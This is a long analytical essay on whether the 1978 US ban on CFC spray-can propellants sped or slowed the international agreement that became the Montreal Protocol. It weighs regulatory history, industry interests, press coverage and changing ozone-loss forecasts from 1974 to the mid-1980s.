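# Whether the 1978 US aerosol ban helped or hindered a global CFC agreement

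## The 1978 ban and the road to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For several decades manufacturers used them to push the contents out of spray cans, to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, to blow plastic foam and to clean machine parts. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In March 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, about two dozen countries accepted the first binding international limits on the chemicals. Writers on the treaty disagree about whether the early American ban brought a global agreement closer or delayed it by making the problem look solved.

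### From spray can to ozone loss

Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in February 1978, traces the chemicals to the General Motors Research Laboratory in the early 1930s. Refrigerants at the time were flammable, toxic or corrosive, and ammonia was all three, but CFCs had none of these faults. After the Second World War, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that a pressurized refrigerant could spray insecticide as a fine mist. Once low-pressure valves arrived in the 1950s, a mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard propellant. By 1973 those two compounds made up about 86 percent of world fluorocarbon production.

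CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are so stable, the same property that made them safe to handle. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks down the CFCs released from a can of hair spray, so over years they drift up into the stratosphere, which begins 8 to 16 kilometers above the ground. There, strong ultraviolet light splits the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then react again, so a single atom destroys a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and can harm crops and other living things.

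In 1974, ozone loss from CFCs was a prediction that nobody had yet confirmed by measurement. It still had two consequences for policy. First, because CFCs from every country mix in the same atmosphere, one country's cuts protect everyone a little, but growth elsewhere can cancel them. Second, because some uses release the gas sooner than others, a government that wanted emissions to fall quickly would start with spray cans. Hoffmann and Klauder give about six months between manufacture and release for a propellant, compared with a much longer delay for CFCs sealed inside a refrigerator or a rigid foam.

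In 1974 the United States made 44 percent of the world's reported CFC output of 1,048,391 tonnes and Western Europe made 32 percent, according to *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis by the political scientist Ian Rowlands. A consultants' estimate for 1973, reproduced by Hoffmann and Klauder, gives the same American share but puts Europe's at 41 percent. The estimate covers a wider class of fluorocarbons and does not limit Europe to the west, which may explain some of the difference. By either estimate, an American rule could cover less than half of world production, while a treaty binding both regions would cover at least three quarters.

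American spray cans released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973, or 62 percent of all US fluorocarbon emissions and about 30 percent of the world's. Hair products, antiperspirants and deodorants accounted for three quarters of the spray can emissions.

### What the rules of March 1978 covered

The US government took nearly four years to get from hypothesis to rule. In June 1975 a federal task force called CFC releases a legitimate cause for concern but deferred to a National Academy of Sciences study then under way. The Academy reported in September 1976 that CFCs do deplete ozone and that some regulation was almost certain to become necessary, but it advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided against waiting. The FDA's commissioner reasoned that a delay would improve the estimates but increase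 the risk, all for the sake of products that "primarily serve as conveniences". On 12 October 1976 both agencies announced that they would phase out non-essential uses.

Three agencies divided the work because none had authority over all aerosol products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) described the division when the three announced their joint proposal in May 1977. The FDA regulated cosmetics, drugs and foods, which made up about 85 percent of CFC-propelled products. The EPA covered pesticides and industrial sprays. The CPSC was responsible for household cleaners and air fresheners, but it let the EPA act in its place under the new Toxic Substances Control Act. The FDA and EPA published their final rules on 17 March 1978.

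The rules took effect in three stages, which EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists:

- From 15 October 1978, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for use in most spray products.
- From 15 December 1978, companies could no longer fill cans with them.
- From 15 April 1979, nobody could ship the finished products between states, although shops could sell what they already had.

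"Non-essential" roughly meant a use that people could easily give up or replace. Deodorants, hair sprays, household cleaners and most pesticides counted as non-essential. Asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides, electrical cleaning sprays and aircraft maintenance products were exempt as essential. The FDA's final rule dropped a proposed exemption for sprays that fix cell samples for cancer tests and added one for ergotamine tartrate, an inhaled drug.

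The ban applied only to aerosol products and exempted a few that made up about 2 percent of earlier sales, according to an April 1979 Harvard Crimson news item misleadingly headlined *Fluorocarbons Banned Totally After Two-Year Phase Out*. CFCs remained legal in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam blowing and industrial cleaning. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) notes that a spray could also still contain CFCs as a solvent or as the active ingredient, as long as they were not the propellant. In 1977 the agencies estimated that propellants caused about 60 percent of American CFC emissions, and they intended to deal with the remaining 40 percent in a second round of rules.

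The expected costs were modest for an industry of this size. The EPA predicted that aerosol firms would lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years. Consumers would save between $58 million and $240 million a year, because a can without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less.

The FDA's final rule, reproduced in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), records comments that the United States should hold off because most countries had not begun to regulate CFCs. The commissioner replied that concern was already widespread abroad, citing two international meetings in the spring of 1977, but conceded that governments differed on how urgent the threat was. The reply did not address the harder question of how an American ban would affect other governments' willingness to follow.

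### Other national bans

Several popular accounts name Sweden as the first country to ban CFC sprays, but they disagree on the date. EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978* differs from JURIST's *Sweden becomes first nation to ban aerosols*, which gives 29 January. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, places the decision in December 1977. Hoffmann and Klauder are probably the most reliable source, since they were writing within weeks of the event. They report that Sweden enacted its law in January 1978, with effect from 30 June 1979. On that dating, Sweden legislated about two months before the final American rules, but the American restrictions began to take effect more than eight months before the Swedish ones. The United States had already announced its intention in October 1976.

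Canada announced in December 1976 that it would regulate CFC propellants, and its industry agreed to halve their use by the end of 1977. Rowlands dates the Canadian ban to 1980. Norway adopted a ban in 1979 that took effect in July 1981. Denmark followed in 1984 with a ban that took effect in January 1987, and New Zealand followed in 1988, after the Montreal Protocol. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues also include Taiwan and the Netherlands. The Dutch entry is doubtful, since the EPA's October 1978 release mentions only a Dutch labeling requirement.

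None of these countries produced CFCs on the American scale. Canada made about 2.5 percent of the world total in 1974. The large European producers (West Germany, Britain and France) did not ban CFC sprays in this period. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979) called for far less than the Americans had already done: a 30 percent cut in member states' use of CFCs in sprays from 1976 levels by the end of 1981, and no increase in their capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12.

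### The fall in spray use before the ban

CFC emissions from American sprays had dropped well before the rules applied, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Hoffmann and Klauder estimated the 1977 figure by reducing the 1973 total by 40 percent, the drop in propellant sales that CFC makers had reported over three years. Similarly, Rowlands cites press reports that CFCs propelled 50 percent of American aerosol products in 1974 and 29 percent in 1977.

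Consumers were part of the reason. Rowland and Molina called for a boycott of CFC sprays in September 1974, and by February 1975 *All in the Family*, a popular television comedy, had used the threat to the ozone layer in a plot. Companies began to compete on the issue. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Within weeks Sherwin Williams, Bristol Myers and Mennen said they would phase them out too, and in August the makers of CFC-free sprays started advertising against CFCs.

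Accounts of Johnson Wax's famous decision to remove CFCs from its aerosols differ on whether it applied in Britain. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* describes a worldwide change that led the company to give up its British antiperspirant business. Rowlands, drawing on a magazine report from July 1975, describes a decision that applied in the United States but not in Britain. The British withdrawal may have come later. Rowlands also points out that the change affected less than 5 percent of the company's American aerosol business, compared with 20 percent of its British one. The change reduced CFC use only slightly, but it was important because it showed customers and rivals that a large firm took the hypothesis seriously.

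State governments also acted. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in June 1975 that took effect in 1977, Minnesota also banned them, and at least 29 states considered legislation. Meanwhile, the 1974–75 recession reduced demand. American output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for all purposes fell by about 20 percent in 1975, more than a year before any federal agency announced a phase-out. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the recession and the boycott on that decline.

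EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with reducing CFC use in American aerosols by approximately 95 percent. If that percentage is measured from the 1973 level, the total fall was some 485 million pounds a year, leaving about 26 million. Around 210 million pounds of the fall had already happened by 1977, so the ban can account for at most the other 275 million or so, a little over half. By contrast, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) states that almost every American company had moved away from CFCs before the federal rules, which is hard to reconcile with 300 million pounds of emissions in 1977.

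The split between voluntary and regulatory decline is rough. Firms that changed their products in 1977 knew that a federal ban was coming, and the FDA required warning labels on many CFC sprays from the end of that October, so some of the decline counted as voluntary was an early response to regulation. But CFC-free sprays were also cheaper, so part of the decline after 1977 would probably have happened without any rule.

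The consumer boycott and companies' early switch to substitutes make it harder to either blame or credit the ban for what followed. Anyone who argues that the ban calmed the American public has to explain why the boycott and new product labels would not have done so anyway. The claim that the ban proved substitutes workable also has to account for the companies that had shown this in 1975. The federal rules plainly added compulsion, since they bound the firms in every state that had not yet switched and made the change hard to reverse.

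### From the first UN plan to London

International work began before the American ban and ran on a slower clock.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1977 | Experts convened by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) draw up a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, a program of research without limits on CFCs |
| March 1978 | The United States issues its spray can rules |
| December 1978 | A conference in Munich recommends a significant global reduction in CFC releases from 1975 levels, with no binding targets |
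| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and cooperation that sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole |
| September 1987 | The Montreal Protocol freezes CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1989 and halves them by 1998 |
| June 1990 | In London, the parties to the Protocol agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

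The Vienna Convention was adopted two months before news of the Antarctic ozone hole, so the hole cannot explain the Convention, though it may explain much of what followed. Even then, a treaty with numerical limits was not certain. When President Reagan sent the Convention to the Senate in September 1985, his covering message referred to regulatory measures that "might in the future be considered necessary". By that time, refrigeration, foams and solvents had pushed American CFC use back above its pre-1974 level.

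### What "helped" and "hindered" have to mean

The Montreal Protocol came nine and a half years after the American rules. That interval does not by itself show whether the ban helped or hindered the treaty, because an agreement might have taken just as long, or longer, without the rules. The drop in American emissions also does not show that the ban helped, since a country can reduce its own pollution in a way that makes an international agreement harder to reach.

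The useful comparison is with a scenario in which the US federal government issues no spray can rule in 1978 and leaves CFC propellants legal until the other large producers accept limits too. Events that did not depend on federal action still happen, including the 1974 hypothesis, the boycott, the Johnson Wax announcement, Oregon's law, and Sweden's legislation in January 1978. The ozone hole still appears, since it resulted from decades of accumulated emissions worldwide. American spray emissions start from about 300 million pounds a year and perhaps continue to decline gradually as cheaper propellants spread.

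The ban helped if it made a global agreement more likely, earlier, stricter, or binding on more of the producing countries, and hindered if it did the reverse. It could also have done both, for instance by delaying the first treaty but strengthening the one that eventually came. The answer would then depend on how to weigh a year of delay against a deeper cut in CFCs.

Waiting was a realistic option in 1976, since the National Academy of Sciences had recommended a version of it. The agencies took seventeen months to go from their announcement to their final rules. If they had first waited the Academy's full two years and then kept the same pace, the rules would have come out in early 1980. Another year's delay would have left the decision to the Reagan administration, which, as Rowlands notes, was averse to regulation of any sort.

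## The two views and the points on which they part

Several writers each supply part of the case that the aerosol ban delayed a treaty, but most of them drew other conclusions from their facts. The view that the ban helped has clearer advocates. Other writers barely mention the ban when they explain the Montreal Protocol, and their accounts suggest that it may have made little difference either way.

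### The hindrance view

On the hindrance view, the ban led many people to assume that the CFC problem was over, because it removed the part of the problem that they handled every day. A spray can released its CFCs in the user's hand, while a refrigerator kept them out of sight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that American consumers responded as they did in the 1970s because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans required little sacrifice.

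Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, come closest to saying that this happened. They study DuPont, the American chemical company that was the world's largest CFC producer. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its controls beyond sprays and eventually ban CFCs altogether, DuPont helped organize producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. But "public interest and media attention had waned" once CFCs were gone from sprays, and an industry lobby was "no longer necessary to discourage further regulation". Maxwell and Briscoe place the loss of interest after the ban but do not quite say that the ban caused it. They also attribute the lull of the early 1980s to scientists' lower estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration's lack of sympathy for new rules.

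Because emissions had dropped, companies that opposed further rules could also point out that the United States had already dealt with its largest source of CFCs, and argue that other countries should catch up before Americans did more.

Regulating aerosols first may also have made later cuts harder. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. describes Congress as dealing first with the uses that had ready substitutes and "putting off until later" the ones that did not. Pielke approves of this order. A supporter of the hindrance view would answer that it left only the expensive, obscure cuts after 1978, while a single law covering sprays, refrigerants and foams would have combined them with cheap, popular ones.

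A similar problem arises between countries. Suppose that two countries each use 100 units of CFCs a year, half of them in sprays. Country A bans CFC sprays early and falls to 50 units. A treaty then requires both countries to halve their use from the level just before the talks. Country B can comply by giving up sprays alone, but Country A has to cut 25 units from refrigeration, foams and solvents, where each cut costs more. If the treaty measured the cut from a year before Country A's ban, Country A would already have complied. Country A therefore has reason to argue about the baseline year, or to prefer a treaty that covers only sprays, and either position can delay an agreement.

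Country A has also given away something it could have traded. Sunstein notes that when the United States began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its spray rules, a change that would have benefited Americans "at little or no additional expense". From the European side, the United States was asking for a concession and offering nothing in return. If it had still been using CFC sprays, it could have offered to stop at the same time as everyone else.

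Maxwell and Briscoe, Pielke and Sunstein each supply material for this chain, but none of them concludes that the United States should have waited. Two other remarks support the chain less than they seem to. Sunstein, citing Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, reports that members of the American delegation said in 1982 that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. Their regret appears to concern whether the science justified the ban, not whether the ban made a treaty harder to reach. The introduction to Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, states that the national spray bans "proved inadequate", but that does not mean they hindered an agreement.

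### The help view

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that early domestic rules, particularly the American ones, strongly influenced industry's later role. US regulation "created the push for initial development of substitutes" because companies learned from it that they would lose CFCs for certain uses. It also gave them a reason to want international rules. Companies under costly restrictions at home did not want foreign competitors to escape them, and any company with a substitute would sell more of it if other countries also restricted CFCs.

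Maxwell and Briscoe, whose paper contains the best sentence in support of the hindrance view, also provide much of the economic argument for the help view. When American demand for CFC propellants collapsed, producers had excess factory capacity and could not raise prices, while European producers went on selling to spray manufacturers. DuPont thus had a weak CFC business to protect and a possible new business in more expensive replacement chemicals, which customers would buy only if governments forced them to. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the resulting alliance with environmentalists as one of "the green and the greedy". Sunstein similarly argues that because earlier rules had already restricted CFCs, American companies had a strong incentive to innovate and "less to lose from regulation at the international level".

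DeSombre writes that companies preferred uniform international limits to the stricter domestic ones "that seemed otherwise inevitable". On this account, they feared future regulation and were not responding to the spray ban itself. The EPA would have had the power to go further even without the ban, because the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 allowed it to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger public health. The view that the ban helped therefore depends on a further claim, that the ban made the threat believable because companies had watched the government act on an unconfirmed theory. This is plausible, but DeSombre does not separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the threat.

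Those who think the ban helped also disagree about substitutes. Pielke sees a "virtuous circle" that began long before the Montreal Protocol, in which regulation encouraged new technology and new technology made further regulation easier. He quotes Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses*: "without regulation there could be no substitutes", although many people also believed that without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation. For Pielke, starting with sprays was sensible because it cost businesses and consumers little or nothing. DeSombre, however, reports that DuPont stopped looking for substitutes for other uses of CFCs at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, with international negotiations under way. If she is right, the ban did little to encourage substitutes for uses other than spray cans.

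The last argument in the help view is that the ban showed good faith. A government that has already imposed a burden on its own citizens shows that it believes its own warnings, and it can ask other governments to do what it has done. This is probably the most intuitive argument for acting first, but it has less direct support in these accounts than the commercial argument does. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, would be the natural person to make it, but his 2005 Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, connects credibility to his delegation's refusal to exaggerate the science and never mentions the 1978 ban.

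### The view that the ban mattered little

Benedick calls science and scientists the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success. In his account, researchers from many countries worked together on shared data and developed a common concern for the ozone layer that outweighed national loyalties. Governments with opposed positions could then negotiate from the same facts. He also says the race for substitutes came after the treaty, because the negotiators made it profitable to look for alternatives by assuring companies that the CFC market would shrink. The view that the ban helped puts the search for substitutes before the treaty.

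In *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (1989), Peter Morrisette, a researcher at Resources for the Future, divides the ozone issue into two stages: a domestic one in the United States and several other countries in the 1970s, and an international one in the 1980s. In *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* he names three factors that produced agreement between 1985 and 1987: scientists understood the problem better, the ozone hole alarmed the public and politicians, and industry could expect affordable substitutes. He includes the American ban in his history of the issue but not among the three factors.

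Rowlands makes the argument more formally in his thesis. He proposes three necessary conditions for an international agreement of this kind: scientific consensus, domestic costs that governments can tolerate, and terms that poorer countries consider fair. He also lists four catalysts that can speed up an agreement but are not required, including the mobilization of public opinion. If he is right, any loss of public urgency after the ban could have delayed the treaty but not prevented it.

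Sunstein's main argument also belongs here, although he contributes links to the help view. He holds that the United States supported the treaty because the expected benefits to Americans, mostly in skin cancers avoided, far exceeded the costs. The benefits were so large that the country would have gained from making the same cuts alone, so by this argument the government did not need an earlier ban to persuade it to sign.

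Other participants and commentators point to trade or domestic politics. Robert Reinstein negotiated several of the treaty's articles for the United States. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), he describes the talks as partly a contest between companies that were ready to sell alternatives and companies that had fallen behind. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* attributes the loss of early momentum to "a powerful industry lobby" and the Reagan government, and counts the spray bans as progress.

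None of these people says that the ban made no difference. Benedick and Reinstein leave it out, but an omission in a speech or an interview is weak evidence. Some of the causes that they and the others name may also have depended on the ban. Morrisette's third factor is substitutes that industry "had begun developing in the 1970s", when the ban was coming or in force. Rowlands discusses the unilateral spray bans under the heading of tolerable domestic costs. The third view is stronger on the ozone hole, which would have appeared with or without the ban. But explaining the whole treaty this way assumes that American companies would have had the same technology and interests in 1986 if they had never lost the spray market.

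Maxwell and Briscoe take neither side, concluding that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. They give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of new American rules as well as to DuPont's commercial position.

### Four questions that divide the views

The two views differ on how the ban affected the public's sense of urgency, the supply of substitutes, the commercial interests of American firms and the American bargaining position. The table shows what one would expect to find if each view were correct.

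| Question | If the ban hindered a treaty | If the ban helped | If the ban mattered little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Americans lose their sense of urgency? | Public concern, press coverage and work on new rules fall soon after 1978 because people think the problem is solved | Concern holds up, or its decline does not delay further action, because the first rule makes the next one easier | Concern rises and falls with scientific estimates and the ozone hole |
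| Did the ban produce the substitutes a treaty needed? | Companies replace CFCs in sprays, then stop work on refrigerants, foams and solvents once the pressure is off | Experience with sprays leads companies to substitutes for other uses and shows foreign governments that cuts are affordable | Serious work on other uses begins when international limits look likely |
| Did American firms come to want global limits? | Having lost the spray market, firms defend their remaining CFC sales more strongly | Firms restricted at home press for the same limits on their foreign rivals | Firms change position when the science or the profits change, and would have done so without the ban |
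| Was the United States in a stronger position to bargain? | It has no spray cuts left to trade, and other governments regard its proposals as self-serving | Other governments take its warnings seriously because it acted first | Each government follows its own costs and benefits and moves when new science changes them |

Both views predict some of the same events, so the timing and the reasons matter as much as the outcome. A decline in public concern around 1980 would fit the hindrance view, but falling estimates of ozone loss could also have caused it. The evidence for hindrance would be stronger if concern fell before the estimates did. A pause in research on refrigerants is equally ambiguous. If DuPont stopped because regulators had reduced their pressure after the ban, that counts against the ban. But if it stopped because customers would never pay more for a substitute while CFCs were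 legal, the pause would probably have happened without the ban.

The timing is a problem for the commercial argument. DuPont and the Alliance did not endorse international limits until 1986, more than seven years after the ban took effect. Anyone who credits the ban with their change of position has to explain why it took so long and why it came so soon after the discovery of the ozone hole.

The help and hindrance views can both be partly right about bargaining. An American proposal to end CFC sprays everywhere could be sincere and also cost the United States almost nothing. Other governments might see the sincerity as a sign that the danger was real, but the low cost to the United States gave them a reason to reject the terms.

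## Whether the ban reduced urgency in the United States

The EPA spent 1980 trying to extend the CFC rules that had taken effect in 1978 and 1979. This is evidence against the hindrance view's first claim, that Americans stopped worrying about CFCs once they had dealt with spray cans. If they had, work on further controls should have slowed soon after the rules took effect. By the time the EPA's effort collapsed in 1981, forecasts of ozone loss were falling and an administration opposed to new regulation had taken office.

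### The 1980 proposal to go beyond spray cans

The EPA never presented the ban as a complete answer. Its *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, made while the agency was still preparing the rules, also suggested exploring an international convention. The agency's concern grew in November 1979, when the National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16.5 percent.

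In April 1980 Barbara Blum, the EPA's deputy administrator, told an international meeting in Oslo that the United States would propose holding its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year. She called this ceiling "neither the first, nor the last, step" and listed the spray can rules as an earlier one (Blum 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). She warned that ultraviolet radiation at the ground would eventually increase by 44 percent even if world emissions stayed at their 1977 level.

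The formal proposal followed on 7 October 1980 as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an American agency describes rules it is considering and asks for comments before drafting them. The EPA summarized it in the Federal Register (1987), in the introduction to its proposed rules for carrying out the Montreal Protocol. The 1980 notice discussed an immediate freeze on production of certain CFCs and a system of marketable permits, in which the government issues permits for a fixed total and lets companies trade them, so that the remaining CFCs go to the users who find them hardest to replace.

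According to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA to propose a curb on anti-ozone chemicals*, the EPA considered substantial cuts in emissions the only acceptable long-term strategy, but would settle for "no growth" while it tried to persuade other countries to do the same.

The companies that made and used CFCs took the threat seriously and founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in September 1980, after the Oslo announcement and a few weeks before the formal notice. Rowlands quotes an industry spokesman who said the Alliance's most pressing task was to convince "Congress, the White House and anyone else" that the EPA's proposal was ill-advised. By the spring of 1981, the Alliance claimed that 260,000 businesses used CFCs, most of them small, and that most uses had no substitute. In July, according to NJIT's chronology, hearings in Washington on protecting small businesses from the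 possible new rules were highly critical of the EPA's notice.

The proposal had already lost its support inside the government. Lambright (2005), in *NASA and the Environment*, writes that the Reagan administration saw existing CFC policy as "more than adequate" and put the EPA's plans on hold. Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA administrator, called the ozone theory "highly controversial" in 1981 and said governments apparently needed more scientific data before taking further action. The EPA did not propose new limits on CFCs until December 1987, three months after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

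This sequence fits poorly with the view that the ban hindered an agreement. The EPA's interest in further controls grew during the two years after the ban, then nearly disappeared when the administration changed.

### What industry said about the ban

In the arguments on record, companies fighting the 1980 proposal did not go so far as to say that the ban had solved the problem. They might be expected to have said so if the ban had let them treat it as solved. *Ozone Depletion Revisited* (1981), an article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, reports that the chemical industry wanted no action until someone had measured significant depletion. Its objection is that such measurements might come only after emissions had passed a tolerable level. Rowlands reports that the Alliance's other arguments were about costs, small firms and the lack of substitutes.

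All of these are arguments that no further action was needed yet, and a company could have made any of them even if the ban had never happened. Companies also had a good reason not to claim that the ban had saved the ozone layer, since they would have had to concede that CFCs were destroying it, which they disputed.

*Ozone Depletion Revisited* says in its abstract that the ban "appeared to have met public safety concerns" until the EPA's October 1980 notice. This is the closest any contemporary source comes to stating that the ban had settled the matter. Lambright's phrase "more than adequate" suggests the same, but it is his summary of the administration's attitude, not a quotation from an official. The ban probably did give people who wanted no further CFC rules a respectable reason to stop there. But an administration that disliked regulation in general would have had other reasons to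 refuse new rules, and the falling forecasts soon became one.

### Public and press attention

Maxwell and Briscoe say the public lost interest after CFCs disappeared from sprays, but they cite no poll or count of news stories to support this. The idea is still plausible, since the ban left only uses that people noticed less and could not easily give up, such as refrigeration.

Newspaper coverage is the closest thing to a measure of attention over the whole period. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites the official UN history's counts of ozone stories in leading newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1985. *The New York Times* ran about 20 stories on ozone depletion in 1982. Ten leading newspapers together published fewer than that in every other year.

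Coverage was therefore low throughout, but the timing does not fit the hindrance view. The count was already below 20 in 1977 and 1978, when American agencies were proposing and issuing the ban, and it peaked three years after the last stage of the ban took effect. If the figures are right, the press had lost interest before the ban could have had any effect. The figures need some caution, however, because a total below 20 for ten newspapers in 1978 seems very low for a year in which the United States banned a common household product. The abstract of *Ozone Depletion Revisited* also describes "prime news coverage" of CFCs in October 1980. The series begins in 1977, so it misses the boycott of 1974–75, when interest was probably highest, and cannot show how far coverage fell.

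The evidence on environmental groups conflicts. Lambright describes environmentalists in the early 1980s as "relatively passive, resting on their laurels" after the ban, which closely fits the hindrance view. But he names no group and mistakenly credits the ban to Congress.

In *Saving the Ozone Layer*, an episode of the history program BackStory, David Doniger gives another explanation for the silence. Doniger, then a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, recalls that late in the Carter administration the government issued a finding that the remaining uses of CFCs also threatened the ozone layer. Under the Clean Air Act, that finding obliged the EPA to regulate further and allowed the NRDC to sue if it did not. The group waited because it feared that Gorsuch would respond to a lawsuit by revoking the finding. It sued only after Gorsuch resigned in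 1983 and William Ruckelshaus, whom Doniger considered guided by science, took over.

Doniger was speaking decades later and had some reason to recall patience rather than complacency. But the 1984 lawsuit fits his account, since it suggests that at least one major group was still watching for a chance to force new rules five years after CFC sprays had left the market. The public may have been less attentive. The program's host reports Doniger as saying that public interest was waning by the time the NRDC sued.

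### How lower output made the danger look smaller

Rowlands describes another way the ban could have reduced urgency, which does not depend on public opinion. When spray can bans reduced CFC production, officials expected less ozone loss in the future. Further rules would then have less loss to prevent, so their benefit looked smaller. Production in the Western world fell between 1976 and 1981, and Rowlands attributes the worldwide decline in use primarily to the American ban.

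He also suspects that officials counted the decline in production twice. Scientists had already allowed for it in their forecasts of ozone loss, but officials then treated it as separate evidence that the problem was receding.

The EPA's account partly supports him. In a 1987 Federal Register notice, the agency explained that the problem had seemed less urgent in the early 1980s because world CFC use was roughly constant. Some countries had followed the United States in reducing their use of CFC sprays, and a weak world economy had slowed the growth of other uses. This is probably the best evidence for the hindrance view, since the agency responsible for further rules names cuts in spray use as one reason that concern declined. However, the people it describes were responding to production statistics and still knew that CFCs had other uses, such as refrigeration.

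The American ban also had a fairly small effect on world production. The earlier comparison of spray emissions before and after the rules showed that the ban can account for a fall of at most about 275 million pounds a year, or about 14 percent of the 1,927 million pounds of CFCs that Blum estimated the world produced in 1977. European cuts contributed too. Rowlands, citing Benedick, notes that European sales of CFCs for sprays had already dropped by more than 28 percent from their 1976 peak by the time the European Community adopted its 30 percent target for sprays in 1980. Most of that drop came from West Germany, which had no ban.

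Constant production should not have reassured anyone, because CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere. Some last for more than a century, so steady emissions still add to the total every year. According to measurements listed in the *Federal Register* notice, atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by 5 percent a year from 1978 to 1985, or about 40 percent over the period. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics and metal parts, increased by about 10 percent a year between 1975 and 1983.

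Worldwide CFC production grew by an average of 5 percent a year from 1983. At that rate, growth in the remaining uses could, in a little over three years, replace everything the American ban had removed. Maxwell and Briscoe find that by the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the earlier fall. Producers expected the growth to continue indefinitely.

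Any false comfort from lower production lasted about five years. In January 1986 the EPA published a Stratospheric Protection Plan, which committed it to reassess the risks and reconsider further controls. The agency later said it had adopted the plan because CFC production was growing again and the science had advanced.

### Falling forecasts and a new administration

Forecasts of ozone loss changed much more than production did. Rowlands collected the Academy's estimates for 1979 to 1984, and *Ozone Depletion Revisited* gives an intermediate figure from early 1981.

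| Date | Forecast of eventual ozone loss | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent | The FDA and EPA announce that they will phase out non-essential sprays |
| November 1979 | 16.5 percent | In 1980 the EPA proposes to freeze CFC production |
| Early 1981 | About 10 percent | The Reagan administration puts the freeze on hold |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | No new limits |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | No new limits; the NRDC sues the EPA |

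Maxwell and Briscoe date the lowest range slightly earlier, to Academy reports from 1982 and 1983. Whichever dating is right, the forecast fell by at least three quarters within five years.

The first part of that fall came from new laboratory measurements of how fast the relevant chemical reactions take place, not from the ban. The estimates of 16 percent and about 10 percent both assumed that emissions would continue at their 1977 level. Later models also included other gases whose concentrations were rising, such as carbon dioxide and methane, which could offset some of the damage from CFCs. Rowlands's point about counting lower production twice may apply to some of the later estimates, but it cannot explain the initial drop.

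Falling forecasts of ozone loss influenced people who had no commercial interest in CFCs. The economist Martin Bailey hypothesized in *Risks, Costs, and Benefits of Fluorocarbon Regulation* (1982) that regulation would do more harm than good, because recent calculations had lowered the estimate of eventual ozone loss to about zero. James Lovelock, the British scientist who had first detected CFCs throughout the atmosphere, wrote in 1984 that politicians might never have acted against the chemicals if they had known what scientists had since learned. Even Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research and believed the threat was real, sided with industry that year in calling for a delay in further bans. Lambright also reports that Donald Heath, a NASA satellite researcher, told the EPA in 1981 that he had found a 1 percent loss of ozone worldwide. The agency called his views "mildly suggestive",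 and Heath decided to wait.

The science cannot be the whole explanation, however. The government announced a phase-out of CFC sprays in 1976, when the forecast was 7 percent, but did not freeze production in 1981, even though the forecast was 10 percent. By then, different people were in charge and the remaining uses of CFCs were different.

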